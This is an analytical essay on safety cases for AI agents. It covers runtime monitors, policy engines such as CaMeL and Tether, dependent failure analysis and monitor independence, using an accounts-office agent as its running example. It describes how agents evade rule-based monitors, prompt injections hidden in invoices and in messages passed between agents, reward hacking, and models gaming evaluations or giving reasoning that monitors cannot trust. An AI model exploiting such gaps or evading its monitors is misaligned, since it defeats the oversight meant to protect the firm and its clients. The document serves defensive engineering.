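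Feakins and colleagues accept guardrails as a way to reduce risk, and their example safety argument includes monitoring after deployment. They don't argue that a model must reach a certain integrity level before a safety case can take credit for a monitor. Their criticism would apply to a firm that added a monitor because it had never analysed its hazards, but not to one that chose a monitor after analysing them.

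In the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, Habli and colleagues ask developers to argue for the safety of the whole system in its context, and to weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns such as fairness and privacy. Claims about an AI component should trace back to what the system needs from it. When that component is a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues pay particular attention to new hazardous behaviours that emerge from its capabilities, and to the open-ended settings in which people use it.

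Habli and colleagues' approach requires an argument about the model, but one in proportion to the risk. If a monitor reliably handled a hazard, a developer could presumably argue that the model needed to do less to control that hazard. The approach would allow that reduction but make the developer explain it.

### If nobody can assure the model

A strong objection from supporters of external monitors is that requiring the AI to meet Level C may amount to a ban, since Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands neural networks well enough to assure them for critical uses. Engineers developed runtime assurance precisely for functions that they could not approve to the required level, so insisting on approving those functions anyway gives up the main benefit of the monitor.

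Pachocki's account of training supports their pessimism. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI can reward a model for good behaviour, but the effect depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected the boundary against manipulating people but broke other boundaries. Developers can also train a model on text that encourages good values, but later training on very hard objectives can teach it to rationalise whatever achieves the goal.

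Feakins and colleagues expect formal proof to struggle with general-purpose neural networks too. It is more promising for narrower networks. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses neural networks in place of a large table of answers. Its designers kept the table as a backup for situations where the networks performed poorly, and used formal verification to show that the two were consistent elsewhere. But this was possible because the table already covered the whole task, and the networks mainly saved memory and power. No equivalent table of correct replies exists for a system that answers an office's email.

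Requiring assurance of the AI itself may be justified even if it amounts to a ban. Airliners already fly without neural networks at the controls, so passengers lose little if a regulator refuses to approve one. Similarly, clerks can pay invoices if an AI system isn't approved to do so. The case for allowing an unassured AI is stronger where people would otherwise go without something important, or where the existing method is also dangerous. If no adequate monitor covers a hazard, the difficulty of assuring the model is not evidence that it is safe.

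If both sides are right that a monitor can't replace assurance of the AI and that nobody can yet provide that assurance, a developer can't make a sound safety case for using a general-purpose system where its failure could be catastrophic. The developer has to reduce the stakes or wait. Pachocki reaches a similar conclusion about training new models. He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

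An accounts office can reduce the stakes more easily. It could give the agent its own bank account with no overdraft and have a clerk transfer in only enough for the day's invoices. If the clerk transfers £3,000, a deceived agent can lose at most £3,000, even if the monitor fails too. The firm might accept that risk based on ordinary testing. It can't limit the loss of a client's secrets this way, because an agent that has read the whole file can leak the whole file. It would have to keep confidential files away from the agent or have a person read every email before it goes out.

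## Whether a simple monitor can recognise and stop the harms of a general-purpose system

If the agent pays from an account holding only £3,000, a bad payment can lose the firm at most £3,000. The firm has no comparable figure for the harm from leaked client secrets. An engineer can verify a monitor only against a specification, so how much of the agent's risk a simple monitor can cover depends on which harms people can specify.

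*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) looked for specifications in 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of AI agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a narrow job stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

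They then examined three narrow jobs: airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Code could enforce 94% of the requirements for the in-car assistant and 60% for the medical records assistant, whose requirements were written by a language model because the benchmark had none.

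The accounts office's agent has a defined job, but it also reads any email it receives. Only some of its hazards resemble the airline's.

### Hazards that a rule on actions can fix

A simple monitor can enforce payment limits and lists of approved accounts and permitted network addresses. It compares a number or a name with a stored one, and an engineer can prove that no action breaking these rules gets past it. The proof doesn't show that a permitted action is sensible. For example, the monitor would allow a £4,000 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

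A rule on single actions also misses harm that builds up over several. For example, three payments of £4,900 would each pass a rule that requires a signature above £5,000. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate can enforce a cap on the total by tracking how much goes to each recipient each day. It can enforce this cap exactly, meaning that it lets no violation through and never blocks a compliant sequence. It can also exactly enforce a rule that nothing goes out after the user withdraws permission.

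Data is harder to follow than money. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to an outside website but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. A monitor that examines only the command must allow both uploads or block both. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The Tether system labels the inventory as sensitive and keeps the label on any copy the agent makes, so it blocks the second upload.

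### Outputs that a sound procedure can check

A checking procedure is sound if everything it accepts has the property it checks for. Suppose the agent writes a program to match bank statements to invoices. A type checker can establish that the program never adds a date to a sum of money, whatever the input. A proof checker can confirm a proof that the program never changes the total, and the checker can be small even if the agent's proof is long and strange. Passing 500 tests would show only that the program handles those 500 cases.

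Bloomfield and Rushby consider extending this to ordinary answers. The AI would submit something like a proof, with its answer as the conclusion and its explanation as the premises, and an automated checker would verify the reasoning and the facts. They class this checker as unassured because it would combine automated deduction with a way to look up facts, such as a natural-language interface to Wikipedia.

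A sound checker verifies only the property the firm specified, which may be the wrong one. A matching program that provably preserves the total can still credit one client's payment to another client. Most of what the agent produces also isn't in a form a checker could accept. The office could run a checker on the agent's code, its spreadsheet formulas and the arithmetic on an invoice, but not on a letter to a supplier about a late delivery.

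### Harms that depend on meaning or context

Suppose the agent falsely tells a clerk that it has confirmed a supplier's new bank details by phone. The clerk adds the account to the approved list, and the next payment goes to a fraudster, even though the agent took only permitted actions. Or suppose somebody in the office asks for the home addresses of all clients who are abroad this month. That person could be posting documents or helping a burglar, and the correct output is the same list in either case.

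Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness is hard to specify or check for agents that do general office work ("I know it when I see it"). They add that the harm may come from what the system is able to do, even if nothing fails.

In the narrow jobs that Hong and colleagues studied, code could not easily enforce rules about tone, rules against making things up, rules about following a procedure, or rules that need common sense. Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. For example, an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A monitor could enforce this by blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

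The office could likewise replace "no email may reveal a client's secrets" with "emails may go only to these forty addresses". A simple monitor can guarantee that the second rule holds. This would stop the agent from sending a file to a stranger, but not from mentioning one client's merger to another client on the list. For harms of this kind, a simple monitor can restrict who receives the agent's messages and which tools the agent can use, but it can't guarantee anything about the content of the messages.

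### Whether general constraints can give assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a developer cannot assure a general-purpose tool by giving its monitor a few general principles, such as never to injure anyone or always to respect privacy, in place of a list of harms. To apply a principle, the monitor would need a model of the world, and that model would have to come from AI, either the monitor's own or the system it monitors. Nobody can currently assure such a model, whether for this monitor or for a self-driving car's.

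They add that even an accurate model might not be enough, because the guard also has to interpret the AI's role correctly. In their example, a user who asks the AI to rewrite a text may be a non-native speaker who wants better English or a student plagiarising an essay. Principles can also conflict. If a self-driving car must either hit another vehicle or swerve into pedestrians, what it should do depends on whether its designers put its passengers first or count all lives equally.

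A theorem by Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, helps to test the argument. It concerns a guard that observes only part of each situation in a given set of possible situations. A sound guard may accept a situation only if every situation in the set that looks the same to it is acceptable. It can accept all the acceptable situations only if none of them looks the same to it as an unacceptable one.

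On this account, a guard needs only observations that separate the cases it must treat differently, which is much less than an accurate model of the world. For payments to approved accounts, the account number is enough. A guard without such observations can be sound only by refusing everything doubtful. Given only the text, a sound guard against plagiarism would have to refuse the non-native speaker too. Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion therefore seems slightly too strong. General constraints could give assurance for a general-purpose tool, but the tool would refuse so much that few people would want it.

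The theorem also supports them, because someone has to supply the set of possible situations, which Alglave and Cousot leave to whoever builds the application. A school that provides a writing assistant knows that its users are students with essays to hand in, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention a Khan Academy teaching assistant that has mechanisms to detect plagiarism. The maker of the underlying language model has no such set of situations. None of the 55 general-purpose benchmarks has checkable rules, which fits this explanation, although their designers may not have tried to write any.

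Tether is a partial counterexample. Sistla and colleagues applied one policy to every task in two sets of coding work, and changed only the labels marking which files were sensitive at the start. The policy is a general constraint on a fairly general agent, and is backed by formal proofs. It works because a monitor can closely observe data moving inside a computer, and because a person has already decided what is sensitive. The argument is persuasive against constraints that name a harm, such as "respect privacy", but it doesn't rule out general constraints on files, permissions and network connections.

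### What policy engines enforce

Since 2025, developers have built several systems that apply written rules to an agent's actions from outside the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) contrasts this with "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the developer puts the rule in the prompt and hopes the model complies. Enforcement through the prompt is much less reliable. When Hong and colleagues stated enforceable requirements only in the prompt, agents violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks.

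AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. In the version described in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, run a predefined action, or have the model examine its own plan. A rule is weaker if its condition requires interpreting a message or its response relies on the model.

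CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, changes how the agent itself works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as invoices, but cannot use tools and can only return values for the plan to use. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only steps that were in a plan based on trusted information.

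If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the client list, an agent running under CaMeL will not send the email, because its plan has no such step. A false account number is more dangerous because it only changes a value in a payment the agent was already going to make, so the policy has to catch it. CaMeL also treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it does not protect against a dishonest clerk.

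A system of agents can lack the property even when each agent satisfies it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three CaMeL agents. One agent summarised untrusted data and passed the summary to another as part of its instructions. The second agent treated the whole message as trusted and obeyed a command hidden in the data. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

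CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) add a check of the whole plan before the first step, so that policies can include rules about order and completion. For example, such rules could require an agent in a security team to get approval before it disconnects a computer, and to close or escalate every ticket it opens. Their system caught all seven unsafe plans that they wrote to break such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result is better evidence of what the added check can do than of how often it is needed.

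Tether deals with agents that can run any command on a computer. The text of a command may reveal little about its effects, so Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the requests it makes to the operating system, and holds back network traffic. Tether then applies the changes if the policy permits everything the command did, and discards them otherwise.

Sistla and colleagues tested the monitor on 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set of tasks and 5.0% in the other. Its scope excludes interactions with databases and other things it cannot trace in detail, which it can only block wholesale. It also excludes "purely semantic attacks", the meaning-dependent harms that break no rule about the flow of data.

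The proofs cover Tether's policy, but the guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and the code that translates low-level requests into actions such as "copy" or "upload". The rule about uploads takes four lines, but an engineer claiming a high integrity level for the monitor would have to account for all of these components too.

### Tasks completed, overhead and who writes the rules

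The evidence on lost usefulness is mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking and office tasks, with comparable task performance. But in tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed only 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. Both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked the same 17 harmless tasks. In another 22, both permitted the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Those failures are due more to the planner, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own version of CaMeL tended to reduce usefulness less as models became more capable.

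In narrow jobs, rules may not reduce an agent's performance. Hong and colleagues found that enforcement maintained or improved task completion rates, possibly because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and tries something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports a case in which gates raised task success by blocking actions that would have silently and permanently corrupted records.

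AgentSpec's rules add only milliseconds of running time, and Wang and colleagues report that they stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs. Writing the rules takes more effort. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most reliable enforcement uses the least accessible languages and requires a programmer's or administrator's privileges. Ordinary users can mostly only write requests in plain English, which the model may or may not follow. In the accounts office, the person who understands invoice fraud probably can't write the policy, so the job may fall to someone who has never seen a fraudulent invoice.

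A language model could write the rules. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1 on hazards for household robots. About 96% of what its rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards, which a monitor would let through even if it enforced the rules perfectly. *ActPlane* (2026) has agents write rules for themselves, such as one that blocks saving new code to the project until the tests pass, but does not let them weaken rules from a higher authority. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes an automatic check that generated rules refer only to things that exist. The check catches an invented account name, but somebody who knows the business still has to confirm that the rule is the one the firm needs.

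### Stopping the agent in time

Recognising a harm is useful only if the monitor can act on it. The monitor must detect dangerous behaviour and react to it in less time than the behaviour takes to cause harm.

A gate that checks each action beforehand meets this condition almost automatically, because a payment waits until the gate releases it. With a monitor that checks afterwards, a harmful payment must be found and cancelled before the bank sends it. Suppose the bank sends the office's payments at 5 p.m. and allows cancellation until then. If the monitor reviews new orders every 10 minutes and a clerk takes up to 15 minutes to respond, cancelling a payment could take 25 minutes. That is fast enough for a payment ordered in the morning, but may be too slow for one ordered at 4.40 p.m., when only 20 minutes remain. The firm could buy a faster monitor, but holding late orders until the next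 day would probably be easier. Tether's disposable layer has a similar effect, because it postpones the consequences of a command until the check is complete.

A check can also come too early. Alglave and Cousot describe an agent that checks a passport application and finds it ready, after which the user edits a required field. The agent's record of a successful check now refers to an earlier draft. Similarly, if the payment monitor approves an order at 10.00 and the firm removes the supplier from its list at 10.05, sending the order at 10.10 breaks the rule. The monitor has to check the order again at the moment of release.

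### A safe state for a half-finished task

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which stops and then goes out of service. Stopping an agent is less reliably safe. Suppose the agent is moving a firm's supplier records to a new accounting system and has deleted the old records but not yet copied the unpaid invoices. If the monitor stops it there, the firm no longer knows whom it owes. If the monitor stops a payroll run after the agent has paid 30 of 50 people, whoever restarts it may pay those 30 again.

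Checking the whole plan first avoids some of these situations, because the monitor rejects a bad plan before the agent acts. But Nikolaou and colleagues could check only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance, because the other six depended on information available only during the run.

There are some obligations that no gate can enforce. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent asks to pay, the gate can't determine whether the confirmation will come. It can't reverse the payment after allowing it, but refusing may block an agent that would have complied.

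It is practically impossible to take back a sent email, a disclosed secret or money that a fraudster has withdrawn. The office can make other actions reversible. It could have the agent move files to an archive for 30 days when it "deletes" them, hold outgoing emails in the outbox for ten minutes, and put irreversible steps at the end of a task. The claim that the monitor can reach a safe state depends on these measures, even though they change the office's systems and not the monitor. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring the result as the share of reversible actions that people can actually reverse within a stated time.

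The monitor itself may fail partway through a task. The design in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* blocks the agent by default if the policy engine fails, which puts safety before availability. An office that used such an agent for payroll would have to pay wages another way if the engine failed on payday.

### False alarms

Suppose the office's agent carries out 200 tasks a day and its monitor blocks 5% of harmless ones, the higher of Tether's two rates. The clerks get ten false alarms a day, or about 210 in a working month. If the monitor also catches one real attack that month, 210 of the 211 alarms are false.

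Bloomfield and Rushby note that operators of automated systems typically either ignore the automation or trust it completely. A clerk who has approved 150 harmless payments will probably approve the next one without reading it. After more complaints about the interruptions, somebody adds a whole group of accounts to the approved list. The monitor's code hasn't changed and every proof about it remains valid, but it now enforces a weaker rule than the one in the safety case.

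Ray shows that, for a given amount of information, there is a best possible trade-off between false alarms and misses, which no combination of rules can beat. At that limit, adjusting the monitor reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the office would have to give the monitor new information, such as the purchase order to compare with each invoice. Ray also warns that blocking an agent changes what it proposes next, so error rates from recordings of an unblocked agent may be misleading. The retries that helped the airline's agent finish its work could also help a deceived agent find a gap in the rules.

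The firm can also ask people for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes requesting approval only for actions that break a policy on information flow, and having the agent choose plans that need few such approvals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample of actions would catch more errors than asking someone to approve every one, but it reports no experiment. Even if the prediction is right, an audit comes too late to stop an irreversible payment, so auditing would suit actions on the archive and the outbox better than bank payments.

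### What would settle how much risk the rules cover

The 74% figure is a share of requirements, but a safety case needs the share of risk that the rules cover. Suppose the office has four requirements and can enforce three of them with rules. If the fourth is client confidentiality, and leaks account for £90,000 of an expected £100,000 in annual losses, the rules cover at most 10% of the expected loss.

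Better evidence would come from incidents and near misses in real deployments. A firm would fix the monitor's rules in advance, run the agent for some months, and then have people who didn't write the rules decide which incidents the rules stopped and how much harm the others caused. The rules must be fixed first because almost any incident looks preventable by a rule once someone knows what happened. Serious incidents are rare, so many firms would have to pool their records.

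Deliberate attacks would give an answer sooner. Testers would try to cause a loss by any route, including those that the monitor's designers call out of scope, and the firm would count every attack that got through. *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests measuring the share of unauthorised actions that the system carries out without asking anyone, and the share of tasks that it refers to a person unnecessarily. The two measures should be used together here, because a monitor can score perfectly on the first by referring every task.

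Either result would apply only to the work the agent was doing at the time. If staff start using the same agent to sort job applications, the payment rules will work as well as before, but they will cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

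## Showing that the monitor is separate from the system it watches

A monitor that enforces a payment rule can't reliably protect the accounts office if the agent can change the approved list, crash the monitor or reach the bank by another route, even if the monitor's code is correct. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the monitor is separate from the agent.

Decomposition requires independence, which rules out both cascading failures, which spread from one component to the other, and common-cause failures, in which a single event defeats both. Freedom from interference rules out only cascading failures, as the certification company exida points out in its explanation of the definitions in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262.

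Both terms cover only failures that violate a safety goal, so the components can still affect each other in other ways. If the monitor crashes and the agent can then make no payments, that is a cascading failure. But no money goes to an unlisted account, so the firm can accept the failure as far as that rule is concerned.

A rare fault shared by the agent and the monitor can let through more bad orders than their unrelated failures do. Suppose the agent orders a payment to an unlisted account once in 1,000 orders, and the monitor wrongly allows one such order in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, one order in a million gets through. But if a shared fault defeats both components on one order in 10,000, that fault alone lets through 100 times as many.

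### Dependent failure analysis, step by step

Engineers search for both kinds of failure with a dependent failure analysis. The *Safety Analysis Guidelines* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, describe the procedure. An engineer starts with diagrams of the components and what passes between them, then works through a checklist of possible causes for each component.

The project's checklist, *DFA failure initiators*, has five headings: shared resources, messages between the two components, shared inputs, unintended effects such as one component using up the memory, and how the components were developed. The last heading includes using the same tools or the same staff, and even different staff from the same social and cultural background.

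In the accounts office, the agent and the monitor might share a cloud account, a server clock, a supplier database and a contractor who maintains the network. The checklist was not designed for AI, so the firm should add the model's supplier to it.

The next step is to trace cascading failures. Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the monitor 50,000 payment orders in a minute. The monitor runs out of memory and stops responding. If the bank connection releases any order that gets no response within ten seconds, the agent's failure has let payments through unchecked. Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description* gives a similar example, in which one component uses up all the processor time available to another. The remedy is to run the components on separate processors, or to use an operating system that reserves processor time for each.

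It helps to analyze common-cause failures in two parts, as nuclear engineers do. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), such a failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. Coupling factors include a shared design, location, maintenance routine or procedure.

Suppose the agent and the monitor read the date from the same server, and that server's clock jumps forward a day. The agent repeats the daily payment run, and the monitor resets its daily spending limit and allows the second run. The cause is the clock error, and the coupling factor is the shared clock. Giving the monitor its own clock is better than trying to prevent clock errors, because it also protects against clock faults that nobody has thought of.

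The engineer then adds a measure to prevent each failure, detect it or limit its effects. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Checklist* requires the measure to act directly on the violation, so staff training on fraud wouldn't qualify for the clock error. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, advises against ranking software failures by likelihood, since a software fault either violates a safety requirement or doesn't. The developer needs a measure for any fault that does.

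Finally, the engineer records each failure, its effect, the measure against it and whether that measure is sufficient. Failures without a sufficient measure stay open in an issue tracker. The engineer must also give a reason for dismissing any item on the checklist, and a reviewer should read these reasons closely. In one of Eclipse S-CORE's examples, the engineer dismisses shared global variables and constants in the mistaken belief that the programming language Rust doesn't allow them. Rust allows them but restricts how a program can change them.

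Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a way to record the remaining doubts in the safety case itself as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. For example, a safety case might claim that the agent cannot edit the approved list. If a tester edits the list with the agent's login, that is a rebutting defeater, because it shows the claim is false. If the tester failed to edit the list, but on an old version of the office's network, that is an undercutting defeater, because the claim may still be true but the test no longer supports it well.

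Dependent failure analysis can find only the dependencies that somebody looks for. *Model-Based Dependent Failure Analysis* (2026) warns that undetected dependencies can invalidate the assumptions behind a safety argument, and finds that modern engineering tools don't support a systematic, efficient search for them. For example, if the system diagrams leave out a contractor's remote access to the machines running the monitor and the AI system, the analysis will miss the failures that the contractor could cause.

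### Partitioning memory, time and communication

The surest way to stop one program from disturbing another is to run them on separate hardware, as in Favaro and Piovesan's motor design. When two programs must share a processor, engineers partition it. ZVEI follows ISO 26262 in considering interference through memory, timing and communication.

A faulty program may overwrite another program's data. If the agent's software overwrote the monitor's data, it might change a payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000. A memory protection unit, which is part of the processor, can block any write outside the area assigned to a program. ZVEI describes this protection as typically necessary for ASIL C and D. A weaker method is to store each value twice, the second time with every bit flipped, and compare the copies before using the value. This detects accidental changes but doesn't prevent them.

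A program can also delay another by occupying the processor they share. A watchdog is a timer that detects such delays by requiring the monitor to reset it at regular intervals. If the monitor is late, the watchdog can put the system into a safe state. A monitor stuck in the wrong part of its code might keep resetting the timer, so the strongest watchdogs also check that the monitor goes through its steps in the right order and on time.

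Messages between programs can arrive late, twice, altered or not at all. The sender can add a sequence number and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the message's contents. The receiver then recalculates the checksum and compares the two. ZVEI also describes plausibility checks, such as not accepting a car speed of 0 km/h only 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100 km/h. Such a check would miss a wrong speed of 98 km/h, but a checksum could detect that the message had changed.

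A reviewer should ask how the developer configured each barrier and ask for tests that try to break it. Testers can try to write into the monitor's memory, use up all the processor time, and send messages twice or in the wrong order. ZVEI adds a check before the software runs. The developer builds the less trusted program with access only to an approved list of the other program's functions and data. If that less trusted program refers to anything else, the build tool reports an error.

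The partition must meet the highest integrity level of any program it protects. If the monitor is at ASIL D, the mechanism that keeps the agent out of its memory must also be at D. Partitioning slows the software down, and older programs may need a redesign because their functions are too interdependent to separate. Carmakers can avoid partitioning by developing everything to the highest level, but the accounts office can't develop its agent to that level.

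If the office runs the agent and the monitor on rented virtual machines in the same data centre, the cloud provider's software acts as the partition. The firm probably can't get evidence that this software meets a particular integrity level. For a program as short as the payment checker, buying a small separate computer would be easier.

Running the monitor and the system it watches on separate computers doesn't remove every dependency. If both programs use the same code to read amounts, as in the German invoice example, they can make the same mistake.

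### The accounts office's analysis

Suppose the office has two monitors, the payment checker and an AI reviewer that reads outgoing emails for client secrets. To save time, the firm's contractor set up both monitors alongside the agent. The analysis might look like this:

| What they share | Threat | Measure | Evidence a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud account | The agent uses up the memory or spending allowance that the monitors need | Run the monitors on separate hardware and a separate account, and hold any payment or email that has no approval | Account records, and a test in which shutting down a monitor stops the payments or emails it checks |
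| Credentials | The agent's login also lets it edit the approved list or instruct the bank | Give each program its own login, with only the permissions it needs | Permission lists from the bank and cloud provider, and a record of refused attempts with the agent's login |
| Input channel | The agent gives a monitor a wrong description of what it is about to do | Have the checker read the actual payment order, and the reviewer read the actual email and attachments | A diagram of the data's route, and a test in which the agent's description differs from the order |
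| Base model | The agent and the email reviewer are versions of one model and overlook the same leak | Build the reviewer on a different model | Written confirmation from each supplier of the underlying model, including any that it resells |
| Training data | Two different models learned from the same material and have the same blind spot | Choose models with different data where possible, and restrict recipients with a simple rule | The suppliers' descriptions of their data, and a note of what they refuse to disclose |
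| Development team | One person misunderstands the payment rule and builds the mistake into both the agent's instructions and the checker | Have different people write them, and a third person test the checker against the hazard analysis | Names and dates on each document, and the mistakes that the tester found |
| Update schedule | One faulty update breaks the agent and a monitor on the same night | Update them on different days, and retest before returning either to work | Version history, and test results for the versions now in use |
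| Logs | The agent deletes or alters records that a monitor or investigator relies on | Use records kept by the bank and mail server, which the agent cannot change | Permission lists, and a comparison of one month's bank records with the checker's log |

Most of these measures are ordinary office administration. The firm can complete them for the payment checker without knowing how the agent's model works. The rows on base models and training data don't apply to the checker, because it has neither.

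The analysis may also reveal a dependency that the firm created by trying to help the agent. Suppose the agent gets suppliers' account numbers from the approved list because invoices are hard to read. If a clerk mistypes a digit when adding a supplier, the agent orders a payment to the wrong account, and the checker allows it because it uses the same list. If the agent instead takes the number from the invoice, its work is harder, but the two numbers differ and the checker blocks the payment.

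It is harder to show that the email reviewer is separate. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) apply common-cause reasoning to the guardrails of general-purpose models. They expect two supposedly different models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. If a developer adapts the same base model once to do the work and once to control the risks, its limitations could affect both versions. Changing the reviewer's instructions, or fine-tuning it on examples of leaks, therefore isn't enough to make it independent.

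*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a similar limit in cars. Technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults. But when components work as designed and still can't cope with the situation, developers can only reduce the influence of common factors, for example by using sensors that work on different principles. In one case, a car is supposed to slow down safely if its lateral control is in trouble, but a slippery road impairs both lateral control and braking, so the car may still crash.

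Eclipse S-CORE treats an analysis as finished only when every identified failure has a sufficient measure. By that standard, the office can finish its analysis of the payment checker but may never finish its analysis of the email reviewer. It can still use the reviewer, but it should record the shared training data as an open doubt and shouldn't lower any integrity level on the grounds that the reviewer and the agent are independent. Testing how often the two miss the same leaks is a separate task.

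An AI system may affect its monitor in ways that ordinary faults do not, so the safety case needs security evidence as well as fault analysis.

### How much a monitor relies on the agent

Separate hardware and logins don't make a monitor independent if all its information comes from the agent. Monitors differ greatly in this respect.

A rule on actions relies least on the agent, provided the record of those actions comes from a source other than the agent. The payment checker reads the order the bank will carry out, so the agent can't mislead it by misdescribing the order. The same rule would be much weaker if applied to a log the agent wrote. OpenAI's layer 3 gets some of this benefit by comparing agents' transcripts with network logs.

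A monitor that uses a different model to read the agent's outputs still depends partly on the agent. It sees the same email as the recipient, for example, but the agent chooses the words. The two models may also have been trained on much of the same data. The firm using them may have trouble checking this, because suppliers rarely know each other's training data and may not want to disclose their own.

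A monitor that runs a copy of the agent's model sees the same email but also has the agent's weaknesses. If the agent doesn't realise that a lawyer's name and a date reveal a merger, the copy probably won't either. The copy can still catch some mistakes, because it has a different task and may notice something the agent overlooked while writing. McDermid and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this arrangement, called deference, in which a developer's safety case relies on an AI adviser's judgement that another AI is safe. Its proponents consider it the most powerful kind of safety argument, but McDermid and colleagues think it is also the most prone to common-mode failure, particularly if a model has learned to game its evaluation.

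A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning depends on the agent to produce the evidence. If the agent leaves something out, even a perfectly separate monitor can't see it. When OpenAI compared this kind of monitoring with others in 2025, it found that the reasoning can still be very informative. McDermid and colleagues note that OpenAI's tests of o1, an early reasoning model, used the written reasoning to find new instances of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They add that it was unclear how accurately the reasoning reflected what the model was doing.

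In 2026, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, at least in some tests. A safety case can therefore treat suspicious reasoning as a reason to intervene, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that an action is safe.

An activation probe is the monitor most closely tied to the system it watches, because it reads signals inside the agent's own neural network. It doesn't rely on the agent to describe its intentions honestly. But the developer has to work out what each pattern of activity means, and a pattern that indicates deception in one model may not do so in the next. When the supplier replaces the agent's model, somebody has to retrain and retest the probe. The supplier may be the only company with the access to do this, in which case the firm would depend on it for both the agent and the monitor.

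Published results for probes mostly come from systems that combine them with other monitors. Anthropic's attack tests, for example, support its combination of a probe and a more capable classifier but don't show how well the probe would work alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both use probes to decide what to examine more closely. A safety case that relied on a probe to clear activity would need stronger evidence.

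A monitor that relies more on the agent isn't always less useful. The payment checker will never detect that the agent is planning to mislead a clerk, while a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might. The office could use both, but only the checker would support a claim that doesn't depend on the agent.

### Who builds, tests and can switch off the monitor

ISO 26262 also uses "independence" to mean organisational separation between parties, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*. This matters because the people who assemble the evidence may have reasons to interpret it favourably. For example, a manager who has promised a working agent by Monday shouldn't be the only person who decides whether the monitor passed its tests.

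IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which people independent of the work judge whether the system is safe enough. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from a maker of industrial control systems, explains how the minimum degree of independence rises with the highest integrity level in the system:

| Highest level in the system | Who may assess it |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
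| SIL 2 | An independent person, or preferably an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or preferably an independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines an independent person as someone "separate and distinct" from the activities and direct responsibilities under assessment. A colleague from the same team could qualify if they had no part in the phase of work being assessed. An independent department must be separate from every department responsible for the work.

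The text of the standard reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* allows an independent organisation to be part of the same company if it has the necessary skills and its management and other resources are separate. A small company may need outsiders even for the lower levels. If the accounts office has 12 staff and its payment rule is at SIL 3, it will almost certainly have to hire an assessor.

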